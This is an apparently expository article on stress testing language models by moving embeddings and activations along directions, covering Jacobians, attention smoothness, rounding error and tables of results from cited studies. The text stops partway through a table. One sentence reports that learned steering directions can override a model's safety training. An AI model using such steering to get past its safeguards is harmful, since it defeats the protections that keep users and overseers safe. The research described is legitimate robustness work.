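# Stress testing language models by moving their inputs along directions in embedding space

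## What a directional sweep is and how it is carried out

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. Internally it works on lists of numbers, which anyone with a copy of the model can change while it runs. In a directional sweep, the experimenter treats one of these lists as a point in space, moves the point in steps along a straight line, and records the output after each step. The output may stay the same along some stretches of the line and drift or jump along others. Some researchers run sweeps to find out how badly rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can disturb an answer. Others use them to look for concepts the model has learned, on the theory that the output should react most strongly along directions that represent a concept.

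### From text to output

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable model that some of the sweeps use, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list, of 2,880 numbers. Embedding space is the space of all possible lists of that length, and tokens occupy only 201,088 points in it. The space around those points is not uniform. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested the assumption that the space around every token is flat and smooth, and found that it fails. A sweep from one token is therefore a poor guide to a sweep from another.

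The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in gpt-oss-20b. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector, so the result after any layer is the initial vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the model's components pass information to one another. If an experimenter shifts the stream at one layer, every later layer receives the shifted version. An internal vector's value for a given input is called an activation.

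A normalisation step rescales the stream before each part receives it. In the gpt-oss models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. If a sweep doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, the next part's input therefore stays practically the same, although later updates then change the longer vector proportionally less.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Only the logits at the last position determine the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that this is because no position can attend to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token.

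Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens and a high one makes the probabilities more even, but, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, no temperature removes the improbable tokens. Many systems therefore also exclude the least probable tokens by keeping either a fixed number of top tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 (top-p). The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Because each new token is conditioned on all the previous ones, as *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) describes, one changed token can alter everything after it.

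The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Under greedy decoding, it measures how much the logits can change before the model picks a different token. An input with a margin close to zero is a near-tie. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the top two tokens in reasoning models are often so close in probability that small numerical errors can swap their order.

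### The procedure

The experimenter chooses a base point x (an embedding or activation from a real run), a direction v (a vector of length one), a list of step sizes e, and a readout (the quantity to record). The model runs once with x unchanged, then once for each step size with x replaced by x + e·v. The weights and the rest of the input stay the same. Because v has length one, e is the distance moved, so sweeps along different directions are comparable.

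Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used this method on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. They shifted the residual stream at layer 6 by distances from 0 to 101. The longest shifts exceeded the average distance between two real activations at that layer, which is about 82. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, moved input embeddings by as little as 10⁻¹⁰, about twelve orders of magnitude less than the longest shifts in GPT-2. Distances in different models and layers are not strictly comparable, but with a gap this large, the two experiments should not be expected to measure the same thing. A step size is hard to interpret unless it is compared with a reference distance, such as the spacing between neighbouring numbers that the computer can represent or the distance between two real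 activations.

A toy model with two input numbers and two possible next tokens, "quiet" and "busy", shows the whole procedure. The logit of "quiet" is always 2.5. The logit of "busy" is 1.0 when the inputs sum to 4.5 or less, and it rises by one for each unit the sum exceeds 4.5. The base point is (1, 2), and the direction is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

| Step size e | Point x + e·v | Logit of "quiet" | Logit of "busy" | Logit margin | Greedy choice |
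|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 2.0) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | quiet |
| 0.5 | (1.3, 2.4) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | quiet |
| 1.0 | (1.6, 2.8) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | quiet |
| 1.5 | (1.9, 3.2) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | quiet |
| 2.0 | (2.2, 3.6) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | quiet |
| 2.5 | (2.5, 4.0) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | busy |

The token changes at the fifth step, just after an exact tie at a distance of about 2.14. The margin starts to shrink much sooner, a little beyond 1.0. The distance to a tie also depends on the direction. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first line, the tie comes at a distance of 15, seven times as far. A very small step from the base point changes nothing in any direction, so an experimenter who tested only such small steps would conclude that the model is completely insensitive.

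### What to record

In the toy model, sampling at temperature 1 would pick "quiet" about 82% of the time at the base point, so two runs could differ even without moving the input. Sweeps therefore use greedy decoding or take their readout before any token is chosen. Islam and colleagues read the final internal vector, just before the model converts it to logits, because what happens afterwards depends on the temperature and the sampling method.

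Lee and Heimersheim instead compared next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when the two agree. The choice of readout can change what an experimenter sees. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, preferred the plain distance between late internal vectors because, they argued, KL plots tend to obscure flat stretches in the response. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of the shift when shifts are small, so even a perfectly smooth response looks flat at the start. The chosen token is a coarser readout still, since it doesn't change until the margin reaches zero. The full generated text is closest to what a user would notice, but it mixes the effect of the original step with the effects of every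 token that followed.

One purpose of a sweep is to find the step size at which the output first changes. If the readout is continuous, the experimenter has to set a threshold for what counts as a change. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) used a KL divergence of 0.5. Islam and colleagues wanted the exact step size, so they enlarged the step until the output changed and then narrowed the interval by repeated halving. This saves many runs, but it may miss the first change if the output changes, changes back and changes again.

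The shape of the response also matters. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took 50 evenly spaced points on the line between the activations of two prompts. Some of their curves were almost straight, while others were flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. Averaging can hide these jumps, because the mean of many curves that each jump at a different place is a gentle slope. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that their reliance on the mean may oversimplify.

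### Choosing the direction and the place

An experimenter has several ways to obtain v, and each suits a different question.

| Direction | How to obtain it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw the entries at random, then scale to length one | How does the model respond to a shift with no intended meaning? |
| Coordinate | Change one entry of the vector and leave the others alone | Does a single entry matter by itself? |
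| Singular | Compute it from the Jacobian, the matrix of the model's first-order responses | Does the first-order ranking of directions hold at real step sizes? |
| Difference between two real activations | Subtract one from the other | Where does one text's output give way to another's? |
| Learned | Adjust v by training until it changes later activations as much as possible | How much can a shift of a given size change the model's behaviour? |

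Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, used learned directions, and found some that override a model's safety training.

Showing that one direction is special requires a fair comparison with other directions, which is easy to get wrong. Heimersheim and Mendel moved a base activation towards another real activation and found that the output changed sooner than when they moved it towards a random point with matching statistics. Lee and Heimersheim later pointed out that a step from the base towards anything else also subtracts part of the base, which has a large effect of its own. When they replaced both directions with differences between two activations that did not include the base, the gap between real and random directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since noted in the original write-up that he is less confident in the result.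 The choice of random directions also matters, because those drawn to match the spread of real activations changed GPT-2's output more than those drawn evenly from the whole space.

A step in a straight line usually changes the vector's length as well as its direction. To separate the two effects, Heimersheim and Mendel also ran sweeps that rotated the vector while keeping its length constant.

The experimenter also chooses where to apply the shift. To apply it at the input, the experimenter looks up the token embeddings, alters one and runs the model from there. *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, an online write-up, feeds embeddings to a model in the same way. An input sweep tests how the entire network handles a vector close to a token's embedding but not equal to it. A shift at a later layer tests only how the remaining layers handle a partly finished computation.

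In their sweeps inside the network, Janiak and colleagues replaced only the vector at the last position and kept the first prompt's vectors at the earlier positions. If the two prompts differ only in their last word, the far end of the line reproduces the second prompt exactly. If the prompts are unrelated, the far end puts a vector from one text in the context of another, a combination that no text produces. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) notes more generally that patching an internal vector in one input's context differs from changing the input.

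### The logic of an architectural stress test

Engineers stress test a beam by loading it until it breaks, to learn how much load it can bear and how it fails. Machine learning has borrowed the term but uses it a little differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses it for evaluations on specially designed inputs that check whether a model behaves as its users require. One type, the contrastive evaluation, modifies a single example and checks whether the output changes in an unexpected way.

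The phrase "architectural stress test" has no established definition. Here it means a test that moves an internal quantity of a model further and further from its starting value until the output breaks down. The purpose is to learn how the model's computation is organised, not to check whether it answers benchmark questions correctly. A directional sweep is the simplest test of this kind.

The comparison with a beam is limited because bending is a failure, whereas a change in a model's output may be correct. If the input moves far enough from "hot" towards "cold", the next word ought to change at some point. A model also has a separate breaking point for every combination of base point and direction, rather than a single rated load, and each sweep measures only one of them.

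Rewording a prompt is the more familiar way to test robustness, but it is more limited than a sweep. It can reach only the points that text produces, which for a ten-token prompt are enormous in number but isolated from one another. The size of the change also can't be adjusted smoothly. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tested GPT-2 with typos, synonyms and shuffled text, and notes that edits such as typos can change how the tokenizer divides a passage, so that token positions in the original and edited versions no longer correspond. A sweep changes one vector by a known amount. However, no user can type x + e·v, and only experiments can show whether sensitivity along such a line is related to failures on reworded questions.

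Researchers use the word "unstable" for three different things. The first is a rounding effect. A step near the limit of the computer's precision can change how later sums round, which may be enough to flip a near-tie, and this is a property of the arithmetic as much as of the model. The second is a jump halfway between the activations of two unrelated sentences. It may mark the border between two meanings the model has learned to treat differently, in which case the output has to change somewhere between them. The third is odd output from an off-distribution point, which is an embedding or activation that no text produces and that training gave the model no reason to handle well. Heimersheim and Mendel concede that some of their results may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely at such points. Repeating a sweep at higher precision helps to identify rounding effects. The other two are harder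 to separate, since a point halfway between two real activations is usually off-distribution as well.

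## What theory predicts about sensitive directions

The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a model responds to very small steps from the base point. An experimenter can use it to predict the size of the internal change during a sweep in any direction. The prediction can be accurate close to the base point and badly wrong further out. It also doesn't establish whether the model will pick another token.

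### The Jacobian and its singular directions

Let f(x) be the readout, for instance the final internal vector, as a function of the vector x that the experimenter shifts. The Jacobian J is a table of rates, with one row for each output number and one column for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which that output number changes as that input number changes. For a small step e in direction v,

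f(x + e·v) ≈ f(x) + e·Jv.

This first-order approximation leaves out terms in e² and higher powers. The length of Jv, written ‖Jv‖, is the directional condition number. It gives the distance the output moves per unit of step along v, so if it is 3, a step of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.03. Numerical analysts often define condition numbers using relative changes, but here the changes in both input and output are absolute distances.

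The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of input directions vᵢ, each paired with an output direction uᵢ and a singular value σᵢ. A step along vᵢ moves the output along uᵢ by σᵢ times the length of the step. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. If a direction v has components aᵢ along the input directions vᵢ, then ‖Jv‖² is the sum of σᵢ²aᵢ². The largest singular value is therefore the largest directional condition number at that point.

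In a space with thousands of dimensions, the maximum growth of a step is a poor guide to how much an ordinary step grows. Take 2,880 dimensions, as in gpt-oss-20b, and suppose that one singular value is 100 and all the others are 1. A step along the most sensitive direction grows a hundredfold. A random step has on average only 1/2,880 of its squared length along that direction, so its typical condition number is √((100² + 2,879)/2,880), or about 2.1.

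The Lipschitz constant is an even more pessimistic measure. It is the smallest number K such that two outputs are never more than K times as far apart as their inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses the standard result that, for a differentiable function, K is the largest singular value of its Jacobian anywhere in the input space. K therefore describes the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive point, which may be a point that no text produces.

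Computing K exactly is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The usual substitute is an upper bound, the product of the individual layers' constants. With 24 layers that each stretch their input by at most a factor of 2, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The network reaches this bound only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

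### What is proved about self-attention

At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to, with weights given by a softmax over dot products between vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof sets one token's vector to zero. Its dot product with every vector is then zero, so it attends to all tokens equally. Moving it slightly away from zero makes the attention weights unequal, which changes the output more when the other vectors are further apart. In the one-dimensional case, the output at that position changes at a rate of a·Var + 1/N, where a is a product of learned weights, N is the number of tokens and Var is the variance of their values. The rate has no upper limit because the variance can be arbitrarily large.

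With three tokens at 0, −10 and 10, and a = 1, the rate at the starting point is 67. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.5, the first-order forecast is that the output rises from 0 to 33.5. It actually rises to 9.9, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value. Another half unit adds less than 0.1 because the softmax has saturated, with nearly all the weight on one token. The response is symmetrical, so a sweep from −1 to 1 gives a flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. This shape resembles some of the curves that Janiak and colleagues recorded between real activations. A single attention step can produce it, but this doesn't establish that attention produces it in trained models.

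The same example shows why the "detached" Jacobian in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does not measure sensitivity. Golden computes it by holding the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function at their values for one input. The resulting map is linear and reproduces the model's output at that input with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden found that a few singular directions account for most of this map, but he also notes that the match holds only at that exact input, not at nearby ones. In the three-token example, holding the attention weights at one third each would give a rate of 1/3 instead of 67.

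Real models bound the inputs to attention by normalising them just before attention or at the end of the previous layer. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved that for n token vectors of bounded norm, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is at most C√n, where C depends on the weights and the norm bound. They also showed that the worst case does grow as √n unless the sequence is extremely long. For extremely long sequences, they give a bound that doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with the square of the norm bound.

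Castin and colleagues then computed the largest singular value of attention layers in GPT-2 and BERT, a text-analysis model from Google. It grew roughly as the fourth root of n, the number of tokens, on ordinary text, and as the square root on inputs constructed to make it as large as possible. If a text becomes sixteen times longer, the worst-case stretching roughly doubles for ordinary text and quadruples for the constructed inputs. Both figures assume that every token's vector can move at once, in whatever combination has the most effect, so a sweep that moves a single vector can't exceed them and will usually stay well below.

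### Normalisation and expert routing

The normalisation step removes changes of length, so its Jacobian has a singular value of zero along the vector's direction. It shrinks a step at right angles to the vector in proportion to the vector's length, so a step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by almost six degrees and a vector of length 100 by about half a degree.

The length of residual stream vectors changes a great deal with depth. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that in Qwen2-14B, a 40-layer model from Alibaba, the length grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer over roughly the first ten layers and about 1.08 per layer after that. A step of fixed size is therefore much smaller relative to the vector in late layers than in early ones, and comparing layers at the same absolute step size can make late layers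 look more robust than they are.

Expert routing can produce a true jump in a layer's output. In a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token, and only the k highest-scoring experts run. Suppose k is 2, the top three scores are 2.00, 1.01 and 0.99, and the model weights the chosen experts by a softmax over their scores. The second expert then has a weight of about 0.27. If a small step swaps the scores of the second and third experts, and their outputs are 3 apart, the layer's output jumps by about 0.8.

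The size of this jump doesn't depend on the size of the step. When the two scores are close enough for a step of one millionth to swap them, the output change is 800,000 times the step, and this ratio grows without limit as the scores get closer. The Jacobian doesn't show the jump, because it is an ordinary matrix on either side of the boundary. Attention and the usual activation functions are continuous, so the output of a model without routing can change very steeply but cannot jump before the decoding rule picks a token.

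### How stretching accumulates across layers

Whether a small shift grows or dies out on its way through the network is a question that physicists ask about weather and pendulums, and some researchers have borrowed their measure. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, per time step, at which two neighbouring trajectories separate. For a network, the layers play the role of time steps:

Λ = (1/K) · ln σ_max(J_K ⋯ J₂J₁),

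where K is the number of layers, J₁ to J_K are their Jacobians and σ_max is the largest singular value of the product. If three layers together stretch a small difference eightfold, the exponent is (ln 8)/3, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling per layer. A positive value means growth and a negative value means shrinkage. The textbook definition takes the limit of infinitely many steps, but a language model has only some dozens of layers, so only the finite-time version applies. A positive finite-time exponent shows that differences grew on the way through the network. It does not by itself show that the network is chaotic.

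Li and colleagues defined a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" to measure whether a small change grows or shrinks from one layer to the next. At layers 10, 20, 30 and 39 of Qwen2-14B, they changed one entry of one internal vector by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, then compared each entry of the next layer's output with the original. They counted an entry as divergent if it changed by more than the original shift and convergent if it changed by less. They found mostly convergence in shallow layers and pronounced divergence in deep layers, and concluded that the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

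There is little evidence for this conclusion. Li and colleagues show the layer pattern for only one input, "Cats are animals". Counting entry by entry can also give the wrong answer about the whole vector. If each of a vector's 5,120 entries changed by a tenth of the original shift, every entry would count as convergent, although the whole vector would have moved about seven times as far as the original shift. Li and colleagues also set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero in every layer, and accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. Because this disturbs the activations again at each layer, it can't show how a single small difference grows.

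In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured the largest singular value directly in two small models, Pythia-70M (six layers) and Pythia-160M (twelve layers). For each layer, he computed how much more the most sensitive direction stretched than the vector itself grew, and averaged the results over eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

| Measurement | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
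|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, corrected for vector growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made single layers much more sensitive. An exponent of 2.32 means that the most sensitive direction stretches about tenfold, compared with about twofold before training. The sensitivity of the whole stack changed far less, because the layers' directions line up less well after training. The coherence figure measures this alignment. It is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretching divided by the sum of the layers' logarithms, and it would be 1 if each layer's most stretched direction lined up exactly with the next layer's most sensitive one.

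These numbers also show that a layer-by-layer bound can be far too high. For trained Pythia-160M, twelve layers at 0.58 give a total stretching of about 1,000. With a coherence of 0.22, multiplying the twelve layers' largest singular values gives roughly 5 × 10¹³, which is too high by a factor of tens of billions. The gap is even larger for a random step, because it doesn't follow the most sensitive direction.

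The results of Farid and of Li and colleagues do not directly conflict, because a layer can stretch its most sensitive direction tenfold while shrinking a shift in one arbitrary entry. Farid's method is sounder, but his models are tiny by current standards, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds in large ones and whether coherence predicts robustness. He also cites an earlier study of simple classifiers by Storm and colleagues, which found that large exponents form ridges in input space along the borders between classes. If language models behave the same way, high sensitivity would often mark a border the model needs.

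### The distance to a changed token

A large internal change may leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a model's Jacobian has only two singular values, 10 and 0.1, and the logit margin is 0.1. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the final internal vector. Suppose g has length 20 and lies entirely along u₂, the output direction for the singular value 0.1.

| Step of 0.05 | Distance the final vector moves | Change in margin | Margin afterwards |
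|---|---|---|---|
| Along v₁ (singular value 10) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Along v₂ (singular value 0.1), with the sign that lowers the margin | 0.005 | −0.1 | 0 |

A step along v₁ moves the final vector at right angles to g, so to first order the margin stays the same regardless of the step's length. A step of 0.05 along v₂ makes the two tokens tie exactly, although it moves the final vector only a hundredth as far as an equal step along v₁. An experimenter who ranked directions by singular value would therefore wrongly pick v₁ as the direction more likely to change the model's prediction.

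The general formula follows in two lines. To first order, a step e along v changes the margin m to

m + e·gᵀJv = m + e·(Jᵀg)·v.

The margin falls fastest when v points exactly opposite to Jᵀg, and it then falls by ‖Jᵀg‖ per unit of step. The shortest distance to a tie is therefore

m / ‖Jᵀg‖.

In the example, Jᵀg has length 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the formula again gives 0.1/2 = 0.05. In most language models, the logits are a linear function of the final vector, so g is the difference between the output vectors of the two leading tokens. A token's output vector is the row of weights that produces its logit. The third-place token may be easier to reach than the runner-up, so a careful calculation repeats the formula for each competing token and takes the smallest result.

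In 2,880 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/54 along the direction in which the margin falls fastest, so the forecast distance to a tie is typically about 54 times this shortest distance. Half of all random directions widen the margin. Random sweeps can therefore make a model look very stable even when a tie is close by.

The formula is accurate only where the first-order approximation behind it is. In the earlier toy model with the tokens "quiet" and "busy", Jᵀg is zero at the base point, so the formula gives an infinite distance to the tie, but the actual distance is about 2.1.

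### Two measures based on first-order theory

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, turned this kind of reasoning into a score for single predictions, the Token Constraint Bound. It starts from the last hidden state h, the vector that the model converts into logits. Let J_h be the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to h, and let ε be the largest change in the probabilities that the user is willing to tolerate. The bound is

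δ = ε / ‖J_h‖_F,

where the Frobenius norm ‖J_h‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, so δ is a cautious estimate of how far h can move in any direction. The estimate rests on the assumption that the first-order approximation holds over the whole distance.

Liu and colleagues derived an exact expression for the norm:

‖J_h‖_F² = Σ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖².

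Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its output vector and μ is the average of all output vectors, weighted by probability. By this measure, a prediction is stable if one token has nearly all the probability or if the likely tokens have output vectors that lie close together. With two possible tokens, going from a 50–50 split to 99–1 raises the bound about 25 times. To test the effect of the output vectors, Liu and colleagues moved the rival tokens' vectors closer together or further apart while keeping the probabilities fixed, and the bound shifted as expected for 90% of prompts.

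They describe the bound as the largest shift a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly. But the bound is defined by the total change in the probabilities, regardless of which token leads. If a thousand tokens are almost equally likely, each probability is tiny and can change only slowly, so the bound is large, yet even a very small shift can change which token leads. Their data on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B show this effect. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens and −0.40 with the logit margin, so a higher bound tended to go with a smaller margin. The bound rose with the margin only among 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

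Very high bounds can't be read as distances either. On one school mathematics problem, a prompt with no worked examples produced a bound of about 49,450 with a logit margin of 11.29. Because the logits are linear in h, the exact distance h must move before the top two tokens tie is the margin divided by the distance between their output vectors. For that to equal 49,450, the vectors would have to be about 0.0002 apart, which is implausible. The softmax had saturated, so the probabilities barely changed near h, and the first-order approximation extended that flatness far beyond the region where it applies. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1, which is a very loose tolerance because two sets of probabilities can differ by at most about 1.4. They use the bound only for comparisons.

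The answer to that prompt was also wrong, so stability in this sense does not indicate correctness. The same problem with a set of worked algebra examples gave 100% accuracy and a bound of only 8.20. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question cut accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 46.97.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound. On ambiguous questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the mean bound rose from 1,983 to 2,734, accuracy from 40% to 70%, and worst-case accuracy on altered prompts from 15% to 30%. They label these figures illustrative, and the gain in robustness may come from better prompts, since they were also improving the prompts for accuracy. A comparison with prompts chosen for low perplexity, which means a high probability for the right answer, is more informative. Average accuracy was nearly the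 same (72% against 70%), but worst-case accuracy was 65% for the prompts chosen with the bound and 40% for the others.

The bound covers only the last step of the computation. The effect of an input shift on h depends on the Jacobian of the entire network, which δ does not measure. Two prompts with the same bound can therefore differ greatly in how far a small change to an input embedding moves h.

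Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the input in *Breach in the Shield*. Their first-order influence measure compares the change in the predicted answer's log-probability with the change in the whole set of answer probabilities, and it can rank the individual entries of an embedding. They shifted the 0.1% of entries with the highest scores in the direction that lowers the predicted answer's probability, then measured accuracy on MMLU.

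| Entries shifted | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Random choice | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Highest Jacobian norm | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Highest influence measure | 60.8% | 73.7% |

The table supports the general claim that sensitivity is concentrated in few places, because selected entries matter a lot and random ones hardly matter. The measure itself adds only about one percentage point to the plain Jacobian norm's result, and it isn't a directional condition number. An entry's score stays the same when the scale on which the entry is measured changes. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that an experimenter can't work out from the score how long a step has to be.

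### Irregular neighbourhoods among token embeddings

Robinson, Dey and Chiang studied how a network's token embeddings are arranged, rather than the function the network computes. Their test counts the token embeddings within a distance r of a given token and tracks how the count grows with r. If the tokens are spread over a smooth surface of dimension D, the count grows as r to the power D, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope D. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a smooth surface. The test also allows for a looser structure called a fibre bundle, in which the dimension may fall as r grows, so only a rise in slope is evidence against a fibre bundle.

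| Model | Tokens tested | Smooth surface rejected | Fibre bundle rejected at small r | Fibre bundle rejected at larger r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The test picks out roughly one token in a thousand. Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, so the test doesn't show that the other neighbourhoods are smooth. In GPT-2, the irregular tokens can appear only at the start of a word, and in Pythia nearly all of them are word fragments. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on language. Some of the tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test have several meanings. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb.

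Those results are measurements, but the further claim that prompts containing these tokens will probably give less stable answers rests on a mathematical argument. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for a "generic" transformer, the shape of the space of token sequences, including its irregularities, carries over into the output if one collects enough output tokens and their number does not exceed the context window. Mistral needs 97 tokens, well within its window of 4,096, while GPT-2 needs 1,038, just over its window of 1,024. Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions whichever estimate of the dimension one uses, but GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with the estimate taken at larger distances.

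The argument has two gaps. First, "generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, but trained transformers aren't a random sample of these. Second, the theorem is about shape, not size, so an irregularity could persist in the output as a difference too small to change any token. A sweep also leaves the set of token embeddings at its first step. In the surrounding space, the network is as differentiable near an irregular token as near any other, so the test gives no reason to expect a large ‖Jv‖ there. Comparing sweeps from GPT-2's 68 irregular tokens with sweeps from ordinary ones would show whether irregularity and sensitivity are connected, but Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on the variability of responses to future work.

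## Sweeps at the scale of rounding error

The Jacobian describes a function of real numbers, where a step can be as small as one likes. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so rounding may erase a very small step. Islam and colleagues ran sweeps at and below this rounding limit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. The output often stayed exactly the same and then jumped by far more than the Jacobian predicts, which they interpret as chaos. Most of their measurements fit a simpler explanation, in which the arithmetic adds a small, roughly constant amount of noise to the output, and dividing that noise by a tiny step gives a huge number.

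### Floating-point spacing

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of binary digits plus an exponent that sets the scale. The float32 format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Float64 has 53, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deployed models, has 8. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between one representable number and the next, called the floating-point spacing, is small near zero and doubles at every power of two.

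| Value | Spacing in bfloat16 | Spacing in float32 | Spacing in float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.00002 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ |

If a result falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, the computer rounds it to the nearer one. In float32, 1 + 0.00000005 is exactly 1, because the sum lies less than halfway to the next number. The order of additions therefore matters. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice still gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.00000012. Every matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products, and a graphics processor may group them differently from one run to the next. This is why repeated runs of the same prompt can differ.

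*Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) gives a bound that separates two sources of error. Let u be the largest relative rounding error of the format (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32), and suppose a function f stretches differences by at most a factor L. If the computer rounds the input and the result, the error is at most

L·u·‖x‖ + u·‖f(x)‖,

plus much smaller terms. The first term is the input's rounding error after f has stretched it, and the second is the rounding of the result. A real network also rounds at every operation in between. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) extends this kind of bound to an entire transformer, in which each component passes on the error it receives and adds one of its own.

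The second term gives a useful reference distance. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the final internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 140. Rounding such a vector to float32 can move it by up to 140 × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶, even if every earlier calculation was exact.

### Plateaus and jumps along a line

In their one-dimensional sweeps, Islam and colleagues moved each prompt's input embedding along a sensitive direction in tiny steps and recorded the final internal vector m. They defined the instability of a step as the distance the output moved divided by the length of the step:

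I = ‖mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁‖ / (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁).

The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama ran on GPUs with 100 prompts from each set. In float32, gpt-oss-20b needed more memory than these GPUs had, so it ran on a CPU with 10 prompts from each set.

| Model and prompts | Mean instability | Median instability | Maximum drift from the start | Mean logit margin | Minimum logit margin |
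|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AdvBench | 3.78 × 10⁶ | 0 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 8.84 × 10⁶ | 0 | 1.46 × 10⁻² | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |
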